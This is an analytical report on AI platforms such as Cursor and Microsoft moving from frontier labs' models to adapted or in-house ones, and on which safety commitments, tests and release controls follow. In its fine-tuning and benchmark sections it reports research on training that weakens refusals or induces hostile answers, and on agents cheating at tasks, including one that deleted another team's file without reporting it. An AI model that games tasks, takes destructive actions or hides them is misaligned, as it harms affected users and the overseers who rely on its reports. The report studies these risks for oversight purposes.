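| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
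| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it beat Moonshot's published score for Kimi by less than a point. Training on the kind of work the product is used for therefore seems to have helped mainly with that work, as Cursor intended, though Cursor also designed the test that showed the largest gain.

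### How much an open model saves

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Training the base itself would therefore have increased Cursor's compute by about a third. Cursor's share rose to 85% for Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model, according to handyai's *Model Drop*, so training the base would have added only about 18%.

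Cursor gained more than those figures show, since it also avoided the cost of Moonshot's failed experiments and of collecting data for a general model. But the more training a company does itself, the less it needs someone else's model to start from. For Cursor, adapting an open model looks like a step towards building its own. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much compute. The two had already trained Grok 4.5 together, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports.

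Composer's price advantage depends on the version. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of what Claude Opus 4.6 cost. But the faster version, which is the default for interactive use, costs $3 and $15, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did.

Most companies could adapt a model far more cheaply than Cursor did. Training Kimi K2.5 on another billion tokens would take about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 133 hours, costing $400 at $3 an hour. The actual cost would be higher because one chip can't hold such a large model, and preparing the data would probably cost more than the computing.

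### Airbnb, DoorDash and the House report

Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each of 25 families of Chinese models it has deployed.

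These volumes help explain why such companies adapt models instead of building them. If Airbnb's 330,000 daily jobs each used 10,000 tokens, and its own model saved $2 per million tokens, the company would save about $2.4 million a year. That could pay for a few engineers and some fine-tuning but not for training a large model from scratch.

The figures come from an investigation published on 20 November 2026 by two Republican-led committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products.

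The point about tracing is stronger. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted references to it. Someone who doesn't know which model a product started from can't look up how that model did in safety tests. The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the difficulty of removal. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months, which is longer than OpenAI's 76 days' notice but much faster than replacing a telephone network.

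The committees acknowledge that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer. None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment from Smalley (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the parts of the report it reviewed (*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

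Earlier, in August, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026)). The newspaper is hardly neutral, but the committees agree that American developers offer no open model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility as Chinese models.

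Alibaba can't take back a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, so Airbnb is safer from suddenly losing access than Windsurf was. But Airbnb could still lose access to later versions. The committees report that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

### What further training can undo

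A developer usually waits until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and uses relatively few examples. Further training changes the same weights. If the new examples contain no refusals, this training doesn't reward the model for refusing, and it may refuse less often even though nobody intended that.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The model then gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%. For a small Llama 2 model, the share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Those models are old, and newer safety training may hold up better under fine-tuning, but a company can't assume so without testing its own version.

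Training on code can also change how a model behaves outside programming. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed so that users asked for insecure code for a class. Cursor rewarded correct code, so Composer probably doesn't have this problem. But the experiment shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in ways that a coding test would miss.

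Cursor's published tests mostly measure whether Composer 2 is a good coding assistant. They cover ambiguous instructions, interruptions, and questions where the model should not edit files. The last of these has some safety value, since an agent that makes unrequested changes can do damage. But none of the tests in the main part of Cursor's report measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in a file, or how much it could help with a cyberattack. Microsoft, by contrast, published jailbreak results for the parent of its GitHub Copilot model.

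Refusals can lower a model's score. When Cursor tested GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's filters blocked five tasks, and Cursor counted each refusal as a failure. That is reasonable for measuring usefulness, but it treats a justified refusal the same as any other failure.

A company that adapts a model has both versions, so it could fairly easily check what the training changed by sending the same thousand harmful requests to each and publishing the two refusal rates. A separate filter that blocked 90% of harmful answers would also reduce the rate of such answers in Qi's experiment from 31.8% to about 3.2%.

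Other people can remove a model's safeguards on purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner say this would cost a few thousand dollars in computing for a recent model from the Chinese lab Zhipu. That is believable, because light fine-tuning needs little computing. They also cite an American developer's finding that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos model from five months earlier. Stopping Airbnb or DoorDash from using Chinese models would not reduce this danger, because attackers could still download the models.

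### Three companies and one model

Moonshot trained the original model behind Composer 2, Cursor adapted it, and the hosting company Fireworks AI provided the platform. Moonshot called this an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Fireworks could presumably stop hosting the model, but Cursor could then look for another host. The contracts may give Moonshot or Fireworks other rights, but neither company has said it had to approve Composer's release.

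None of the three was among the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. xAI had signed them, and it later signed the safety chapter of the European code. SpaceX's purchase gave Cursor the same owner as xAI. If SpaceX applied xAI's published safety promises to Composer, that would be an example of safety practice spreading.

Cursor may have legal duties in Europe regardless of what it has signed. Its further training used about three times as much compute as the base model's training, far more than the one-third of that compute that would make Cursor the provider of the new model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, using roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the total for Composer 2 would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵. That is above the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, but less than a quarter of California's threshold. Cursor could argue that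 a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose, or that some of the compute it counted shouldn't count under European law.

By contrast, fine-tuning on a billion tokens, as in the earlier example, would use only about one part in 30,000 of Kimi's original training compute. A company that did this to run a support assistant would not become the model's provider, so those duties would stay with Moonshot.

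## Which safety commitments follow the model

A safety commitment applies only to the company that made it, so a platform that replaces a lab's model with its own does not take on the lab's commitments. The platform's own commitments apply instead, if it has made any that cover the new model. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have made quite different commitments, and none of them signed the newest set of voluntary commitments, from September 2026.

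### What each company has signed and published

President Trump published that document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. The accord says a developer should have strong internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

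Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft announced 16 days later that it had finished pre-training MAI-Base-2, its largest model. Signing would have meant accepting an outside auditor, whereas Microsoft's own framework relies on internal auditors.

The table covers the 2023 White House commitments, the 2024 Seoul commitments, the European code and the 2026 accord. The entries on who approves a release at OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain than the rest because they come from the labs' 2025 policies, which may have changed.

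| Company | Commitments signed | Own safety framework | Safety report on a recent model | Outside evaluators | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All but the 2026 accord | Yes | MAI Thinking 1, without tests of dangerous capabilities | US government; outside vendors | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Apple | White House 2023 only | No, only general principles | No model card for Core Advanced by late October | Unknown for safety; researchers can test privacy | Apple, but the approver is unknown |
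| Amazon | All but the 2026 accord | Yes | Nova 2.0 Lite | Unknown | Amazon, but the approver is unknown |
| Google | All four | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon | Outside groups; US government | Internal review bodies and executives |
| Meta | All but the European code | Yes | Muse Spark | Apollo Research | Senior managers |
| OpenAI | All four | Yes | GPT-6.2 Astra | Four groups with access inside the company; British government | Executives, but a board committee can delay it |
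| Anthropic | All four | Yes | Fable 5.2 | METR staff with access inside the company | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer |

The other platforms resemble the labs far more than they resemble Apple. None of the seven companies is known to have given an outside evaluator a veto.

### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. The researchers answered them using what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question and agreed 75.6% of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

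OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13.3%). The average was 53.3%. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta averaged about 21 points, compared with 24.5 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public safety information with the government and the point for having red teams cover every risk the commitments named.

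These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would score badly. Apple also had less time than the others, since it signed only five months before the cut-off. But of the companies that built audio and image models, only Apple got no points for marking AI-generated content. Several other companies got full marks on that promise without doing anything, because they built no such models.

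Companies scored lowest on protecting unreleased model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and the average score was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also report an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores.) Some companies may have kept quiet about their security to avoid helping thieves.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership may help, because the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but careful companies are also more likely to join.

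Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Microsoft did not show this, although it had hired most of Inflection's staff nine months before the cut-off. It may have had the practice without documenting it, but hiring a lab's staff evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will adopt the lab's practices.

### Safety grades and measured behaviour

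Newer ratings leave out the platforms that are replacing labs' models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies, but not Microsoft, Amazon or Apple. The index covers six subjects, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

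Ownership explains little of this ranking. The top two companies are independent labs, but so is Mistral, which came last, well behind Google and Meta. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any model works in practice.

The security startup Gray Swan tests the models themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

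The next table puts the three measures together.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 76.7% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded | Unknown |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded | Unknown |
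| Meta | 66.7% | Fourth of nine | Unknown |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded | Unknown |

Gray Swan's front page lists no Microsoft or Amazon models, though its 78 reports may include some. A business that wants to know whether Copilot became more or less likely to cheat when Microsoft switched models can look up the cheating rate for OpenAI's model but may not find one for Microsoft's.

Google's results vary so much that a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Flash models are Google's cheaper line, the kind a router is likely to use for routine work. But models that aren't a company's best can still behave well. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of runs.

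A company's signature on a safety accord is no better a guide to how its models behave. Elon Musk signed the 2026 accord for xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Nvidia signed too, and one of its models was the easiest of 24 to break in Gray Swan's November contest, where 11.4% of attempts succeeded. Both companies may have trained these models before they signed, so models they train later will be a fairer test.

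Companies that adapt open-weight models have a particular reason to check them for cheating. The Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers on cheating. Moonshot trained the model that Cursor used for Composer 2, though Cursor's further training could have made cheating more or less common.

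### Access for outside evaluators

The labs have recently given outside evaluators much more access than the platforms have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get the kind of access employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

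METR will publish its own assessments. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, explains that Anthropic can't veto publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, which readers would otherwise have no way to judge.

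OpenAI similarly announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could make an assessment much less useful if the model goes on sale in the meantime.

Microsoft's main new arrangement is with the US government. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Microsoft also works with AI safety institutes in other countries and has set up a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities.

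Government testers learn what a model can do, while METR's staff can also learn what Anthropic did about it, for instance whether managers ignored a warning before a launch. But METR can only publish its criticism, whereas the government showed in June that it could force a model off the market. If a platform gave both of them access, they would check it more completely than either could alone.

A platform that builds its own model can let testers examine it with the safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes British government tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models found a way through. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the tests showed what the models could do if someone got past those safeguards. A platform that reaches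 a lab's model through an interface would need the lab's help to arrange such a test.

### Whether building spreads safety practice

The evidence mostly doesn't fit the idea that building a model leads a platform to adopt safety practices. If building had that effect, the practices should appear when the platform starts to build. Microsoft scored 22 out of 30 in Wang and colleagues' assessment for the period to the end of 2024, when Copilot still depended on OpenAI's models. By then it had also signed the White House and Seoul commitments. Apple was already running its own models on millions of devices but got the lowest score.

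Microsoft's agreement with government testers better fits the idea that commitments follow the model. Microsoft signed it about six months after setting up its superintelligence team and a month before presenting its first family of models. The agreement involves sharing early versions of unreleased models, which a company can only do if it has its own. But Google and xAI signed the same agreement, so the government's interest in testing frontier models probably explains much of the timing.

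Amazon's tests of Nova for dangerous capabilities are the clearest example of safety work spreading to a platform, since Amazon would have had less reason to run them if it had only resold Claude. Microsoft also did new safety work on MAI Thinking 1, including jailbreak tests.

Platforms that build their own models take on safety work, but they have made few new public promises as a result. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord, even though they now train more capable models and so had more reason to sign it than they had to sign the earlier commitments.

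Promises that a company can keep by doing nothing also make safety commitments look more widespread than they are. A platform with no image model of its own automatically keeps a promise to label images made by its models. If it later builds one and labels the output, its score stays the same even though its behaviour has improved, whereas labelling nothing lowers its score. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for companies at different stages of the supply chain, to distinguish a company's responsibilities as a model developer from its responsibilities when it puts models into products.

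### Whether commitments cover or demand less

Some Microsoft customers are now covered by fewer safety commitments. OpenAI's best models are advanced enough to fall under the Seoul commitments and the strictest parts of the European code. Microsoft's MAI Thinking 1 probably isn't, and the smaller coding model based on it, which GitHub Copilot sometimes uses in place of OpenAI's models, is even further from the frontier.

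How much this matters depends on which requests move. Suppose a platform gets 100 million requests a day and moves 80 million of them to an in-house model that its commitments don't cover, so only 20% of its traffic is still covered. Suppose also that 1,000 of the daily requests ask for seriously dangerous help and that 900 of those are difficult. If the router sends difficult requests to the lab's model, that model still receives 90% of the dangerous requests.

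That calculation assumes that the router chooses the model. If users can choose, as they can in many coding tools, an attacker can pick whichever model refuses least. That model may be less capable, so the worrying case is an in-house model that is good enough to help with an attack but still below the threshold for testing.

A small change in wording could close some of this gap. The White House commitments that companies signed in July 2023 cover models more powerful than any released so far. Wang and colleagues found that the White House changed the wording for the eight companies that joined in September, so that their commitments cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The September wording covers a platform's new flagship even if it is months behind the labs' models. Microsoft and Amazon signed the July version. It is unclear which version Apple signed in 2024. If it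 was the September version, Apple's promises may cover Cloud Pro after all.

It is harder to judge whether commitments have become less strict, because the labs' own promises have changed. Reviewers for the Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The first two are independent labs and the last two are platforms, so integration can't be the main cause. Competition is more likely.

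Microsoft's framework still contains a promise to pause if the company can't reduce a model's risk enough. A customer who moves from a lab's model to a Microsoft model covered by the framework could therefore end up with a stronger promise on paper. But the promise doesn't apply to models below the framework's thresholds, so in Microsoft's case, which models the framework covers is a bigger concern than how strict it is.

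The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. A platform that replaced a lab's model in 2024 might have avoided a ban that the lab would have relaxed within two years anyway. It is therefore fairer to compare a platform's commitments with the lab's current ones.

### Who could stop a release

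Control has moved more clearly than either practices or promises, though the labs' earlier power was often weaker than it looked.

| Product | Who could stop it before | Who can stop it now | How the earlier check worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot features on Microsoft's models | Microsoft or OpenAI, through their joint board | Microsoft | Microsoft reportedly ran one test without the board's approval |
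| Siri's hardest requests | Apple or OpenAI | Apple, or Google by ending the hosting | OpenAI could refuse individual requests |
| Amazon services that switch from Claude to Nova | Amazon or Anthropic | Amazon | Anthropic set limits but relied on Amazon to notice misuse |
| Google's products that use DeepMind's research | Google, and perhaps DeepMind's ethics board | Google | The board isn't known to have stopped anything |
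| Cursor's coding agent on Composer | Cursor or the lab | Cursor, or its hosting company | Labs threatened or cut supply over ownership, not safety |

Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without waiting for the joint board's approval. Labs restricted Windsurf's access to their models, and almost restricted Cursor's, when a competitor was buying each company. These cases suggest that the safety check platforms have lost was more a possibility than something labs regularly used.

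Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is the strongest evidence on the other side. The restriction kept a dangerous ability from most customers, including those of Anthropic's cloud partners, for at least two months. If Amazon had trained an equally capable model, Amazon would have decided whether to restrict it. It might have made the same choice, but the people running its large cloud business would have been asking for the model.

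A platform that drops a lab's model also loses the lab's checks on itself. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the committee was satisfied. Microsoft's board oversees its framework, but Microsoft hasn't described a committee with that power. Under the 2026 accord, Microsoft would need an independent board committee to oversee its model controls, but that committee wouldn't necessarily be able to delay a launch.

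### Ownership, size, capability and law

A platform's model usually differs from a lab's in ways besides ownership. The platform is larger than the lab, its model is often less capable, and the two companies may have released their models under different laws. Some comparisons hold one or more of these factors roughly constant.

A company's size alone explains little about how it handles safety. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world, yet their scores on the White House promises were 60 points apart. Smaller companies aren't always better either, as Cursor published less about Composer 2's refusals than Microsoft did about MAI Thinking 1's. Size does affect what a company can afford, since a $5 million test is trivial for Amazon but might be a serious expense for a startup.

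The effect of law is clearest at Google, which published its safety reports much faster after the European duties began. Public criticism also grew in that time, so the law may explain only part of the change. Ownership explains none of it, because Google owned DeepMind throughout.

The effect of capability is harder to separate from that of ownership because most in-house models lag behind the labs' best. Google tested Gemini 4 Argon much more thoroughly for dangerous capabilities than Microsoft tested MAI Thinking 1. Google owns the lab that made Argon, so a platform can test thoroughly when its model is at the frontier. Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite show that a platform can also test a less advanced model thoroughly.

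Copilot is the best case for isolating the effect of integration because Microsoft uses both its own models and OpenAI's in it. MAI Thinking 1 resisted jailbreaks about as well as the labs' models did, so changing developers doesn't seem to have weakened ordinary refusals. Customers did lose the labs' testing for dangerous capabilities, but Microsoft could restore such testing while keeping its own model by lowering the threshold in its framework.

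This comparison relies on Microsoft's own tests. Gray Swan or a government institute could settle it fairly cheaply by running the same tests on both models inside Copilot, with the same tools connected. It would be even better to repeat the tests each time Microsoft moved a feature from one model to the other.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

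Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the most to address the transfer of control, because it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could block a release whether a lab or a platform had trained the model. But a platform could still avoid review by moving its users to its own weaker model if the definition of "advanced" excluded models like MAI Thinking 1.

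Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It could stop a platform from releasing a clearly dangerous model, but it would do less to make the platform's ordinary tests as strict as a lab's.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If the law covered Microsoft's and Amazon's models, evaluators would have something like the access to them that Anthropic has granted METR. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. A platform that trained its own model would take on that liability. It might avoid the liability by licensing a model instead, which would give it a reason to keep buying from frontier labs. Congress could remove that incentive by also making platforms liable for the models in their products.

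Washington is also considering whether to give the 2026 accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the resulting rules covered every frontier developer, Microsoft and Amazon would need outside auditors even if they had not signed the accord. Either route could be slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, while Microsoft's superintelligence team took seven months to present its first reasoning model.
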